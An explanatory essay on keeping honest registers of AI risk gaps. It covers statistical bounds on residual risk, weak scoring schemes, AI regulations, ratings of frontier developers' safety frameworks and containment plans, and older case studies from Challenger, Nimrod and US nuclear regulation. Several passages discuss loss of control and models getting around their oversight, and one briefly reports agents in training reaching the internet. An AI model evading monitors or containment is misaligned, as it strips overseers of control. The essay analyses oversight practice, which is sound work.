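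(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 300 tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is 40 failures a day across 4,000 daily chats. Accurate wording would be "no failures in 300 tests, so up to 40 a day are possible". The true number may well be zero, but the retailer would need about 12,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to one a day.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred variations on one message provide little more evidence than a single test, and a random sample of September's chats is weak evidence about a fraudster who first appears in October. The bound also applies only to the kind of event the team tested. For the cap, 500 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.6% of attempted large refunds, a much smaller number than 0.6% of all chats.

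When some tests fail, the entry should give a range for the failure rate. The six customers out of 200 in the last entry come to 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. With 500 valid damage claims a day, 6 to 32 customers could be losing money each day.

Srivastava adds that the team should set its limit for the upper bound before it runs the test. In a made-up example, also about a refund agent, the limit is 10%. None of 25 forced attempts at an oversized refund succeeds, but the upper bound is 13.7% (Srivastava uses a slightly stricter formula), so the safeguard stays "unresolved". A further test with 60 attempts and no successes gives a bound of 6%, and the safeguard passes. If the team had chosen its limit after seeing the first result, it could have picked 15% and passed the safeguard then.

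Srivastava's rule is that residual risk must be either an upper bound or an explicit statement that nobody can estimate it, with a reason, and "never silently zero". An empty cell in a spreadsheet counts as zero when somebody adds up the column. In the made-up example, the entry for harm from the refund policy itself says that nobody can estimate it because no data on outcomes exist. The retailer couldn't estimate wrongful refusals either until staff read 200 claims.

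### Evidence with an expiry date

Test results become outdated when the system changes. In R-BED, each piece of evidence has a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. The team also records which versions of the model, prompts, tools and controls it tested, and how heavily the result depends on each. If the evidence depends critically on a component, a major change to that component invalidates the evidence. A minor change requires a new test, while a small patch requires only that a person confirm the result still holds. The requirements are lighter when the evidence depends less on the component.

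It is hard to know what depends on what. A new model that enters foreign currencies differently could make the 500 tests of the cap worthless, even though those tests seem unrelated to the model. Srivastava covers part of this problem by requiring a new test after any change larger than a patch if the team has listed no dependencies. An incomplete list would still let stale evidence through. The scheme also does not model the effect of many small patches, which can add up as small permission exceptions do.

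One independent researcher, Srivastava, developed R-BED and published it as a preprint in November 2026. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated any of it and sets out seven hypotheses for others to test. One is that teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost, which a retailer with one programmer could reasonably question. The rule against silent zeros needs less proof, because it only requires people to write down what they already know and what they don't.

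### Why scores can hide a severe gap

Many registers reduce all this to a score. The *AI Risk Register Template* from Aona AI, a software vendor, has users rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

These numbers are only ranks, so an impact of 5 is worse than an impact of 1 but not necessarily five times worse. Suppose the retailer gives a likelihood of 1 to events it expects once in ten years and 5 to daily events. For impact, it gives 1 to losses below 100 dollars and 5 to losses above 100,000 dollars. A fraud that takes 517,000 dollars once in ten years then scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a daily mistake that costs 20 dollars also scores 5 × 1 = 5. But the fraud costs an average of 51,700 dollars a year and the mistake 7,300, and only the fraud could put the retailer out of business.

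Averaging the scores is worse. If four entries score 4 and one scores 25, the average is 8.2, which looks mild on a scale up to 25. The team can lower the average further by adding trivial entries.

Setting separate thresholds for likelihood and impact avoids multiplying the two scores but can still drop a severe risk. In Khoo and colleagues' example of a hypothetical research assistant, the team must select controls for a risk only if its impact is at least 3 and its likelihood is at least 4. A risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would not qualify. For their second example, an agent that writes and deploys web apps, they lower the likelihood threshold to 3, and 25 of its 48 risks qualify. A simple remedy is to require a decision on every risk with the highest impact, whatever its likelihood.

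Aona AI's template has a further problem for system-level gaps. Users calculate the residual score by assuming that "the controls operate as intended", but small refunds add up even when they do. A careful user would leave the score unchanged, while someone who glanced at six working controls could easily lower it.

Scores are still useful for sorting a long list quickly. They shouldn't decide whether a gap is acceptable.

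### Judging the entries together

Someone has to review the register as a whole, because risks that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. The finance director accepted a possible loss of $48,000 in the first entry and $42,000 in the second. Each is below the $50,000 the retailer can bear, but if fraudsters tried both methods, the possible losses would total $90,000.

Losses in the same unit can be added this way as long as none is counted twice. Harms to customers don't belong in the sum. Srivastava keeps such harms separate and produces no overall score, which seems right here because no saving for the retailer makes up for a leaked address. Under the R-BED rules, an irreversible harm such as a leak also blocks unrestricted use of the system while the relevant safeguard remains unresolved. The retailer could keep the assistant running only within limits that prevent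 the leak. Serving fewer customers would not be enough, because it would reduce leaks without preventing them.

The interim measures in the first two entries also depend on the same on-call person, and both fail if that person sleeps through a phone call. A reader who takes the entries one at a time will not notice this, so it helps to list the people, accounts and services that more than one entry depends on.

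In one bad but plausible week after Christmas, the number of chats doubles. Even if staff make every hourly check, the worst case in the first entry rises from 48,000 dollars to about 82,000, because fraudsters can take twice as much in an hour. This is a good reason for the finance director's acceptance to expire at the end of November.

The last things to weigh are the entries marked as unknown and the hazards missing from the register, which nobody can add up. For the missing hazards, the overlap between two teams' lists gives at least a rough estimate of how many there are.

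### When to close an entry

An entry can close only when the hazard can no longer occur, for instance because the retailer has stopped the assistant from paying refunds, or when a permanent control covers the hazard and has passed a test against it. The owner should write the test into the entry before anyone builds the control.

A gap stays open in the register even after its risk has been accepted. When a provider could not fix an approved finding, FedRAMP kept it on the "Open" tab of the provider's plan, and the provider had to reassess it periodically. CMS reviews accepted risks at least once a year. Insurance does not close a gap either, because it reimburses the retailer without preventing the fraud or helping customers. Going 90 days without a fraud is also not enough to close a gap, since by the 3/n rule that record is compatible with one fraud a month.

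The person who closes an entry should not be the one who did the repair. At CMS, a system's security officer may close low and moderate items, subject to spot checks, but a cyber risk adviser closes the high and critical ones. If penetration testers found the weakness, they retest it and close the item themselves. The retailer is too small for all of this, but its finance staff could test a limit that its programmer built.

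Closed entries should stay in the register, with their reopening events, for as long as the system runs. CMS requires teams to keep completed records for a year, but the change that undoes a repair may come much later.

Suppose the retailer adds an automatic limit on each day's refunds and finance staff simulate 60 fast frauds. The limit stops all of them, which puts an upper bound of 5% on its failure rate. That meets the manager's target, so she can close the part of the first entry on fast frauds. The slow fraud stays open under its own number. She also has to reopen the decision on wrongful refusals, because a daily limit causes more of them.

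## What the rules require in writing, and what developers publish

None of the main AI laws requires the retailer to keep its gap register. If it followed voluntary standards, it would record some of the same information. But the binding duties to document AI risks apply mainly to suppliers of AI for certain sensitive uses and developers of the most powerful models.

| Text | Who has to write | From when | Who reads it |
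|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices | the manufacturer | 2000; current edition 2019 | regulators and auditors; users learn of significant remaining risks |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | any organisation that adopts it | January 2023 | buyers and end users, for residual risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | any organisation that adopts it | December 2023 | its managers and, if it wants a certificate, an auditor |
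| Article 9 of the EU AI Act | the provider of a high-risk AI system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | public authorities, on request |
| Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice | developers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | underlying legal duties since 2 August 2025 | the EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California's SB 53 | mainly large developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | 1 January 2026 | the public and state officials |
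| New York's RAISE Act | large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | the public and state officials |

### The overall judgement in medical devices

ISO 14971 is the oldest of these texts and comes closest to requiring a gap register. A manufacturer must identify the hazards of its device, both in normal operation and when something fails. It must then evaluate the risk from each hazard, add controls where needed and evaluate the remaining risk. It must also check whether any control has created a new hazard. A retailer that followed this rule would notice that a daily limit on refunds leaves honest customers unpaid.

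The manufacturer then judges all the remaining risks together and weighs them against the benefits of the device. It must choose its method and criteria in advance.

Suppose a hospital pump has 12 hazards, and each causes a wrong dose in 1 of every 10,000 treatments. The manufacturer accepts any single hazard that causes fewer than 2 wrong doses in 10,000 treatments, so all 12 pass. But if the hazards rarely coincide, together they cause about 12 wrong doses in 10,000 treatments. That is six times the limit for a single hazard, and somebody has to decide whether the pump's benefits justify the combined risk.

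The manufacturer would therefore have to record a system-level gap as a hazard that no control reduces, and the gap would count towards the overall judgement. However, most of the record stays in the manufacturer's files, and the standard does not prescribe how to combine risks of different kinds.

The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model. A pump has a stated use and a benefit that doctors can weigh against its risks, but the same model may write poems for one customer and issue refunds for another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models and were written with narrower systems in mind.

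### Each hazard and the whole, in EU law

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the same two-stage judgement for high-risk AI systems. The provider must reduce risk until both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable. It must document this work and keep it up to date for as long as the system is in use.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

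A refund assistant is not on the list. If the retailer started to offer loans and had the assistant assess whether customers could repay them, that would be a listed use, and the provider would have to record the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A system-level gap is by definition a hazard that somebody has identified, so it counts as a known risk.

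Even then, not all of the retailer's gaps would qualify. Fraud that costs the shop money does not threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, but a rule that shuts out blind customers could, because it may discriminate against them. So the provider might have to document the equivalent of wrongful refusals but not of small refunds that add up, even though those refunds could cost the shop $517,000 in one attack.

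Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Suppose harm spreads at night because the retailer's staff go home at 8 p.m. An outside supplier can't change those hours. It may have done enough if its instructions state how quickly somebody has to respond, and the retailer then has to deal with the gap.

Article 9 requires providers to consider how the Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, affect one another when they apply together. Unlike STPA, it does not prescribe a search for hazards that arise between the parts of a system. A provider that tested only the individual parts could argue that it had not foreseen such a hazard, and an authority would have to show that it reasonably should have.

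The provider keeps the full record for the authorities. Companies that use the system receive instructions, which must describe known circumstances that could put health, safety or rights at risk. A customer who is refused a loan would see neither the record nor the instructions.

### What the voluntary standards ask for

Two outcomes in NIST's framework directly concern gaps. Manage 1.4 covers documenting negative residual risks for buyers and end users. Measure 1.1 applies earlier, when an organisation chooses how to measure its risks, and covers documenting those it "will not – or cannot" measure.

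Under Measure 1.1, the retailer would have recorded, before staff read those 200 damage claims, that it did not know how many customers had not received refunds they were owed. The measure also covers risks that an organisation could measure but chooses not to, so the cost of measuring a risk is not a reason to leave it out.

A system-level gap would have to appear under one outcome or the other. But NIST's framework is voluntary and nobody certifies compliance with it, so a company can announce that it uses the framework without documenting either kind of risk.

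ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary too, but an outside auditor can certify an organisation that follows it. The organisation assesses its AI risks, chooses controls and compares them with a list in the standard's annex. It then writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or excluded each control. Designated managers have to approve the plan and accept the risks that remain, much as the finance director did in the retailer's register.

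This process would record a gap that the team already knew about, because someone would have to treat or accept the risk. It helps less with a gap that nobody has noticed. The comparison with the annex finds only compliance gaps, so an auditor could rightly certify a retailer that had never thought of adding up its small refunds.

The standard requires a separate assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, so a team has to look beyond the company's own losses and is more likely to find wrongful refusals. The organisation does not have to publish the result.

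### What frontier developers owe regulators

Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the EU code of practice and follow it to show that they comply with binding duties. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Before such a model goes on the EU market, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the safeguards, their limitations, and the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

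These are close to the fields of a gap register. A hazard that the safeguards miss would naturally go under "Limitations", and the foreseeable conditions resemble the events that reopen an entry. A developer that knew its safeguards left a route to a systemic harm uncovered would have to address that in the report to justify releasing the model. The report could omit a smaller harm, however badly the safeguards covered it.

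The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy collected by the evaluation group METR, uses the same four categories and includes a similar search for additional risks.

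California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework and follow it. The framework describes how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, assigns responsibilities and protects its models from theft. It must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and tools overseeing it.

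A risk is catastrophic under this law if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The law mostly requires developers to describe how they manage such risks. A developer can describe its procedures accurately without listing the problems those procedures have failed to solve. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The summary might mention a gap, but the law does not require a section on gaps.

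SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

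The ban makes a published account more reliable but not more complete. Suppose a frontier developer published "All controls passed testing", the line from the retailer's evasive register, while knowing that two of its safeguards, used together, left open a route to a catastrophe that no test had covered. The sentence would be true, but a court might well find it misleading. A developer that published nothing about its tests would have made no statement that the ban could apply to.

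New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern from January 2027. The main difference for record-keeping is that developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, while California normally allows 15 days. Like SB 53, the act sets out what a framework must describe, so a framework would not automatically have to include a system-level gap.

### How the published frameworks score

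Companies began to publish safety frameworks before any law required them. Sixteen promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each. Zero meant the framework did not mention the subject, and a firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

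The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢⱼ is company j's score on it, this "peer ceiling" is

Σ wᵢ × maxⱼ(sᵢⱼ) = 54%.

So a company could score 50% higher than Anthropic using only promises that it or its competitors had already made, though one company might not be able to keep them all at once.

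The totals matter less for gaps than a few of the individual results.

| What the framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| A process for finding previously unknown kinds of risk | nine companies score 0%, the other three at most 10% |
| Monitoring for new risks after release | nine companies score 10% or less |
| Safeguards against loss of control | median 6%; highest 30%, OpenAI |
| A measurable target for safeguards against misuse | no company above 10% |
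| Reasons to believe that meeting the safeguard targets keeps residual risk acceptable | no company above 50% |
| A role for internal audit | seven companies score 0% |

The first result is the most serious for system-level gaps, because a framework limited to familiar categories does not cover hazards that fall between them. In its first framework, OpenAI set up a workstream to add new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the version they scored. The omission barely affects the total scores, so Anthropic and OpenAI could rank highest without scoring above 10% on this criterion.

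The companies mostly addressed loss of control by describing research they intended to do. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was actively researching approaches. These may be honest answers to an unsolved problem, but an outsider can't learn from them what would protect people if a dangerous model arrived before the research was finished.

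Some commitments became vaguer during the study. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review its decisions, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". This change makes it harder to identify who is responsible, a problem the STECA analysis also found in developers' public documents. xAI also changed several firm commitments to things it "may" do.

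A low score does not prove poor practice, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. A company that searched hard for new risks but left this out of its framework would still get 0%. A company can also do less than its framework says. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Frameworks also get credit for including a commitment even if the process behind it is badly designed.

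There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had scored, and the new version dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's long public explanation of that change as a better way to revise a commitment.

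Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers much more than the frameworks, again put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the top three places. The zeros are more reliable than the ranks because anyone can check a framework for the missing process.

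### How persuasion left the list and came back

A company can also stop listing a risk it once tracked. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a Future of Being Human paper that Andrew Maynard published on his website in July 2026, describes one such case. Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He calls a risk an orphan when the companies' formal safety processes are not set up to handle it, even though it may matter greatly to society.

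OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion, the use of models to change people's beliefs. Persuasion had its own scale from low to critical, as cyberattacks did. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. The new version covered only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that it would handle the problem through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

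In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this reason "entirely unpersuasive". He also put the argument to o3, an OpenAI model, and got a recommendation to bring the category back.

In the gap formula, OpenAI removed persuasion from H. This did not by itself make persuasion a system-level gap, because some of the controls remained. But OpenAI no longer published thresholds for persuasion or commitments about what it would do if a model crossed one, so outsiders could not tell how much of the hazard the remaining controls covered.

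In May 2026, persuasion returned to OpenAI's list of risks as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote the framework to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. The category includes influence operations and election interference. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime. In his view, persuasion returned because regulators had begun to influence the list.

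That is convincing, since OpenAI itself describes the document as an account of how it meets its obligations. But it was mainly the EU code that brought manipulation back as a category. The code names manipulation as a risk that every signatory must assess, while California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. The new document does set a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. An accident that killed 500 people would meet this threshold but not the one from 2025, while an election swung by false messages might meet neither.

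Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks remain in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He uses the term "safety differential" for the difference between the risks a company selects and those a regulator selects for it.

Persuasion supports some of these filters better than others. OpenAI gave severity as its reason for removing persuasion. Measurability also fits, because the company now argues that many manipulation risks are easier to address by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. Auditability is hard to separate from measurability, since an auditor has little to check without a threshold. Competitive cost is the hardest to show, because a company is unlikely to give it as a reason. The nearest public evidence comes from Stelling and colleagues, who found clauses in the frameworks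 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that let a developer consider competitors' behaviour when deciding how much risk or protection is acceptable.

The four filters are a plausible explanation drawn from a few companies' documents, and not every company fits, since Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its own framework. Maynard's paper is also a preprint. Fable 5, a model made by one of the four companies the paper compares, wrote an earlier version with his guidance, and he then spent three days rewriting it without the model's help.

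### Weaknesses that OpenAI names

OpenAI is more candid about manipulation in its document for regulators than in its framework, which left it out. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. The document describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation.

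OpenAI decides whether to release a model by reviewing the tiers for each category and estimating the residual risk. It does not deploy the model if that risk is above an acceptable level. It also records why the risk is acceptable and when that justification might stop holding, as the EU code requires. For manipulation, however, the company has no tiers to review and does not yet estimate severity or probability, so it has very little basis for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable.

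If OpenAI wrote a gap register entry for people using a model to distort public opinion on a large scale, it could easily fill in some of the fields. Tests before release miss this hazard because it depends on what users do later, and the interim measure is monitoring after release. The acceptance field would be much harder to fill in, because nobody has said how much manipulation would be too much.

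Nuclear weapons are another example. OpenAI writes that it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It points to barriers other than its own safeguards, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Measure 1.1 in NIST's framework calls for this kind of statement, in which a company identifies a risk it cannot properly measure and explains why. Readers can then dispute the explanation, which they could not do if the document only reported that nuclear risk was low.

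OpenAI writes that its tiers for loss of control, apart from those on AI self-improvement, "remain exploratory" and may change substantially. The document applies to models inside the company only when a model might get around the mechanisms that oversee it. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside the company two months later. A regulator could have learned from the document that this was one of its less developed parts, but not that agents in training had already found a way onto the internet that May.

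### Plans for a model that resists control

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, assessed what five developers had published about controlling their own models. *De OpenAI a Meta*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, gives the overall grades, which are based on six practices, including containment, monitoring and outside review. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F. Guidelight gave Google credit for its latest safety plans but marked it down because it had not yet put them into effect.

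One of the practices is to publish a containment plan, which takes effect when a developer detects a model trying to get around human control. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight expects the plan to state which permissions the company will withdraw, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut it down completely. With such a plan, a developer would have already decided much of what OpenAI was still working out after the July attack.

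The companies rank differently on how well they explain what they would do in an emergency. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, while Anthropic tied with Meta for last place, even though it was one of the two best-graded companies overall, with a C+. Guidelight noted that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 did not mention restricting a model's deployment.

According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian news report, OpenAI earned its score by suspending work after safety incidents and describing what had to happen before work could restart. Guidelight found no formal public plan for the next incident. OpenAI's record therefore looks better partly because it had incidents and had to explain its response. A developer that had no incidents, or had not noticed any, would have had less to show.

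Guidelight counted only public material, and the companies used this in their defense. A Google spokesperson told reporters that the assessment did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risks. OpenAI said it has, and has used, a process for restricting permissions, suspending work, limiting deployment or taking a model offline.

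The objection is partly fair, and Assodigitale also notes that a company without a published plan may still have an internal one. But Google and Meta could have confirmed that a plan existed without revealing its contents, and outsiders still can't tell from their answers whether either company has one.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go beyond publication by requiring large developers to build and maintain a technical means of shutting down their models in an emergency. Some of the developers it covers may not have one now. Each company would still have to decide who may use the switch, on what evidence and how quickly, and would record those decisions in a containment plan.

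## Whether honest registers make systems safer

A written record protects nobody unless someone acts differently because of it. The argument for keeping an honest one is that several people will.

The finance director learns from the retailer's entry on small refunds that a fast fraud could take 48,000 dollars, and can weigh that against the benefits of keeping the assistant running. The manager owns the entry, so she has a duty to fix the problem, and her colleagues know whom to ask if the repair is late. Staff who assumed that the six controls covered everything learn that no control adds up the refunds, so they stop relying on a check that doesn't exist. An auditor can check the entry against the payment records.

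No published trial appears to compare AI teams with and without such a register. Older industries have kept lists of known dangers for decades, though, and official inquiries and audits describe what people did with them. Inquiries usually follow disasters rather than prevented accidents, so they help explain how registers fail but provide little evidence of how often they work.

### The joint on the Critical Items List

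The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped from one of the booster rockets through a joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

NASA had listed that joint as a danger more than three years earlier. Its analysts had worked out what would happen if each component of the shuttle failed under the most adverse conditions. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "Criticality 1" meant that a component's failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle. "Criticality 1R" meant that this could happen only if both the component and its backup failed. Criticality 1 components broke NASA's fail-safe rule, so each needed a waiver before it could fly, and NASA recorded them on a Critical Items List.

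The joint was first rated 1R because it had two rings. In a 1977 briefing, NASA engineer Leon Ray said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable because the joint could open too far and leak. The Presidential Commission also cites memos in which Ray urged a redesign and questioned whether the second ring was a real backup. NASA eventually changed the rating to 1, and the list's entry for the joint is dated 17 December 1982.

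So the entry was honest, and it was where a decision-maker would look. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme, approved the new rating after some organisations at NASA's Johnson Space Center agreed in writing. According to the Presidential Commission, he relied on a telephone conversation with Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, and did not convene the board that controlled the programme's requirements. His approval allowed the project to apply for a waiver. NASA granted it, and the shuttles kept flying with the same joint.

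According to the Presidential Commission, managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, first failed to recognise the problem with Challenger's O-rings, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. NASA played the problem down in briefings as it got worse. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president about damage to the rings. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he called flying "without fear of failure" a "mistakenly accepted position". The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the rubber rings, but managers at both organisations rejected a delay.

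A successful flight can make a waiver seem more justified than it is. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but by the 3/n rule that record is consistent with losing as many as one flight in eight. The damaged O-rings were better evidence of the risk than the safe landings, because they showed the seal was already partly failing.

An expiry date on the waiver would have forced NASA to consider that damage. NASA might well have renewed the waiver anyway, because the manager of the booster project would have had to argue for delaying his own project, and everyone above him had launches to keep on schedule. Recording a danger in a register can bring it to the attention of the person with the power to stop, but it cannot give that person a reason to stop that outweighs a deadline.

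### Open hazards in a finished safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded in the executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct.

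The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on its safety case between 2001 and 2004. A team at the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The categories overlapped, and hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was in both.

In 2004, the record for hazard H73 truthfully showed that nobody had properly assessed it, but the people who relied on the record did not look. At handover meetings BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them.

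The ministry's team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for these ratings "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The entry now looked settled, although neither the fuel nor the duct had been moved. A related duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004, which in a gap register would have been an obvious reason to reopen the decision.

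The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could not correct the record either. The safety case had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write it and very few people there knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This judgement is hypothetical but persuasive, because the hazard was already on the list and proper assessors would have had to ask why a compartment with fuel and a very hot duct had no fire suppression. But the assessment would have helped only if the ministry had then paid for a repair or grounded the fleet, at a time when budget cuts were its main concern.

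The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator it set up in April 2010. It rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", which he had hoped would stop people from assuming that the answer was "safe". Haddon-Cave, in his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), welcomed the creation of duty holders, who are personally answerable for an aircraft's safety. BAE apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

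The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on hazard logs now contains some useful precautions. Under *Hazard Log*, normally only an administrator can add, edit or close an entry, while everyone else who needs the log can read it. *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells projects to mark hazards as closed, never delete them, and keep the log for the system's whole life. These rules would preserve the history of an entry like H73, but they would not stop somebody with the authority to rate it "Tolerable" from doing so without good evidence.

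### A public list of nuclear safety issues

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not run the reactors it regulates, so the people who keep its list of safety problems do not have to pay for the repairs. The NRC's *Appendix G*, a history of the programme, recounts that in December 1977 Congress ordered the commission to plan for "unresolved safety issues" and report its progress every year. The list has been public since then.

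From 1983 to 1999 the staff ranked issues mainly by risk. They ranked an issue "high" if it could add more than 1 in 100,000 to a reactor's yearly chance of a large core melt, or more than 5 in 10,000 across all affected reactors together. The second threshold catches risks that look small at each plant. If an issue adds 0.9 in 100,000 at each of 100 reactors, every reactor is below its own limit, but the total is

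100 × 0.9 / 100,000 = 9 in 10,000,

which is well above the limit for the whole group.

An entry could also affect a licence. NRC rules require a company seeking approval for a new reactor design to propose solutions to every relevant unresolved safety issue, and to other issues of medium or high priority. The designer must therefore address these issues before anyone builds the reactor. At NASA, by contrast, the project responsible for the joint could ask for permission to leave it unchanged.

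Some entries led to physical changes. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Screening and Assessment of Proposed Generic Issues* (2019) describes an earthquake issue for which plant owners reassessed their risks and had to modify plants that were less safe than they had thought. According to a footnote in the audit, the implementing office had the issue by September 2010, before the 2011 Fukushima accident with which the auditors associate this work. This is therefore a rare documented case of a hazard that was listed before a disaster elsewhere made it urgent.

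Other entries stayed open for many years. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critical watchdog report from the Project on Government Oversight, found high-priority issues that had been open for nearly 20 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #35* gives the example of GSI-191, the danger that debris could block cooling water after a pipe break. The NRC accepted it as a high priority in September 1996, when it affected nearly two-thirds of operating reactors, and 18 years later it was still unresolved at many of them.

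The NRC maintains that its staff resolved the issues with significant potential risk "in a timely manner". That is hard to accept for GSI-191, although the programme is slow by design. The inspector general's report gives typical times of 9 to 18 months to screen a proposed issue, 1 to 3 years to assess it and 5 to 10 years to implement a solution. An issue that goes through every stage on schedule takes about 7 to 14 years. An AI developer may replace its models several times in a single year.

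The NRC had published the issue and its date, so critics could at least count the years since then, which nobody outside the Ministry of Defence could have done for H73.

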